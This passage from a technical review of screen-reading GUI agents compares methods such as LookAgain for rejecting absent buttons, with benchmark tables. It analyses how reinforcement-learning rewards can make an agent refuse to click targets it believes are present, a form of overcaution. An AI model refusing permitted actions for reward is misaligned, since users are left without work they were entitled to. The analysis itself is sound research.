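2. The model writes down what it makes of the patch. It can then propose another box, which leads to another patch, or end the process with `confirm`.
3. `confirm` takes one of two values. "Success" accepts the last box as the answer. "Failed" declares the instruction impossible on this screen, with an explanation.

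This design suits the case of the missing Submit button. A model with a layout prior would propose the bottom right corner and then receive an enlarged view of the blank space there. The full screenshot stays in the conversation, so the model can still look elsewhere before reporting that the button is absent.

A second look doesn't always help. Without special training, the procedure improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's, because Qwen changed answers that had been right. The researchers therefore trained Qwen3-VL in two stages. They first trained it to imitate examples produced by Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which ended with a successful click. They then used reinforcement learning, giving the main reward for confirming a point inside the target or, if the target was absent, for declaring failure.

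The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | OSWorld-G, absent targets rejected | OSWorld-G, present targets found | VenusBench-GD, absent targets rejected | VenusBench-GD, present targets found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 56.7 | 57.3 | 62.3 |
| LookAgain-8B | 57.4 | 74.7 | 70.6 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | – | 67.0 | 55.1 | 65.6 |
| LookAgain-32B | 50.0 | 78.4 | 69.6 | 71.3 |

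The paper doesn't report the untrained models' rejection rates on OSWorld-G, but Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score of 51.3% implies that it rejected almost none of the 54 absent targets. LookAgain-8B rejected 31 of them and also found more of the real targets. The paper concludes that the gains don't come from refusing too much. The results give some support for this, but the paper doesn't report the false rejection rate, which could be as high as 25.3% on OSWorld-G.

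### What refusal training can cost

The same paper has the clearest evidence that learning to refuse can damage ordinary grounding. The researchers also trained Qwen3-VL-8B with reinforcement learning to answer after a single look. They ran this training once with refusal examples and once without.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | ScreenSpot-Pro | UI-Vision | VenusBench-GD overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
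| Untrained | 47.1 | 23.3 | 61.5 |
| One step, no refusal examples | 55.7 | 31.9 | 66.6 |
| One step, with refusal examples | 47.6 | 26.2 | 65.4 |
| LookAgain-8B | 60.2 | 38.8 | 69.8 |

The refusal examples lowered the model's ScreenSpot-Pro score by 8.1 points, which was almost everything it had gained from training. Zhang, Meng and colleagues attribute the loss to the model refusing more often when the target was present, but they don't report how many times this happened.

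The reward may be part of the reason. If the one-step version used the same reward, declaring failure is rewarded with probability P(absent), and clicking is rewarded with probability P(present) × P(hit | present). Suppose the model would hit a tiny icon only 20% of the time when it is present, and estimates a 30% chance that it is absent. Refusing then earns 0.30 on average and clicking earns 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so refusing is the better choice even though the model estimates that the icon is probably there. An enlarged patch makes a hit more likely and so weakens this incentive to refuse, which would fit LookAgain's better results.

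Refusal examples may also be less necessary than they seem. The one-step version trained without them scored 66.6% on VenusBench-GD, where 14.6% of the targets are absent. To reach that score without rejecting any absent targets, it would have had to find 78% of the present ones, well above LookAgain's 69.7%. It probably kept some of Qwen3-VL-8B's ability to refuse.

LookAgain takes longer than answering once, because each `locate` command requires another round. The model used more rounds for smaller targets, so the method is slowest on the dense screens where it helps most.

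### Stopping partway through a task

In a longer task, an agent needs a way to stop as well as a way to reject a single element. The prompts that Jin and colleagues reproduce all include a way to stop. UI-TARS-1.5 can call the user and submit the task as failed, while GUI-Owl and Qwen2.5-VL can end it with the status "failure". Jin and colleagues' own format has an INCOMPLETE action that requires a reason. The phone agents in Cheng and colleagues' removal test had no such action, so they may have clicked on some hidden targets because they had no alternative.

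The option is of little use if training never rewards it. In Jin and colleagues' training, an action earns its reward only if its type matches the recorded one, so an agent that correctly reported a missing button would earn that reward only where the person or program that recorded the task had also given up.

False rejections become more serious as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent runs MEGA-GUI's check before each click and stops for good at the first rejection. If the errors are independent, the probability of wrongly stopping somewhere in *n* steps is

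1 − (1 − 0.033)<sup>*n*</sup>

That is about 29% for ten steps and 49% for twenty. The agent should therefore try again after a rejection before ending the task. It can wait for the page to finish loading, scroll down or go back a page, and then repeat the check on the new screenshot. This can also find buttons that exist but are out of view. Repeating the check on the same screenshot would help less, because a model that overlooked a button once is likely to overlook it again.

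### Checking the click against the page code

An agent that runs in a browser can also use the page's code to check whether a button exists. Checking is trivial for a text-only agent because software can compare each action with the list of valid ones before carrying it out. This would catch every invented action, but the agent would still have to find a better one.

For an agent that outputs coordinates, the software can query the browser for the element at the chosen point. The browser returns the form or the page background if the point is on blank space, or a button with the wrong label if the point is on Cancel instead of the intended button.

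The check goes wrong when the code and the pixels disagree.

| | Submit button visible on the screen | No Submit button visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Check finds one in the code** | Correctly allows the click | Allows a click on a button the user can't see |
| **Check finds none in the code** | Blocks a click on a real button | Correctly blocks the click |

The top right case occurs if the software only searches the page's code for a button called "Submit" and finds a hidden one. Checking which element the browser finds at the exact point avoids most of these errors, because browsers skip elements hidden in the usual way. A fully transparent button can still pass this check.

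The bottom left case is harder to avoid. If an application draws its controls on a canvas, the browser reports only the canvas. An icon may also have no label, so nothing in the code shows that a paper plane means "send". Kwak and colleagues cite custom-drawn controls as the reason research moved from structured page data to screenshots. Many desktop programs and all remote desktops viewed as video provide no usable code.

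It is therefore safer to respond to a mismatch by checking the screenshot again than by rejecting the report outright. The code is good evidence of what a click will do, but a report about the screen should follow the screenshot, which is better evidence of what the user can see.

### Would these remedies work on a removed Submit button?

None of the remedies with published rejection rates has a result for strongly expected elements that were removed from the screen. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on elements that suit the page but whose absence few users would notice. MEGA-GUI's check was tested on bad instructions for desktop screens, and LookAgain was tested on those as well as on instructions with altered details. Jin and colleagues drew their error-prone requests from existing task datasets, and the back arrow is their one example of a missing element that a user might well expect.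 Activation steering has been tried only on a text-only agent.

Lan and colleagues' study of photographs gives reason to expect worse results from a feasibility check. Models reported objects that had been replaced far more often than objects that had never been in the picture. A feasibility check is a similar task, so the context that misleads the agent could mislead the check too. If MEGA-GUI's rejection rate were half as high for absent elements that the context suggests should be there, the check would break even only when about 8.8% of targets were absent, instead of 4.6%.

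LookAgain has a better chance in principle, because its second picture shows little beyond the exact place where the prior led the model to report a button. A check against the page code doesn't depend on visual expectations. A removal test could compare the remedies directly if each were run on both the original and the edited pages. The original pages would also give each remedy's false rejection rate (how often it rejects a button that is really there), which most of these studies leave out.
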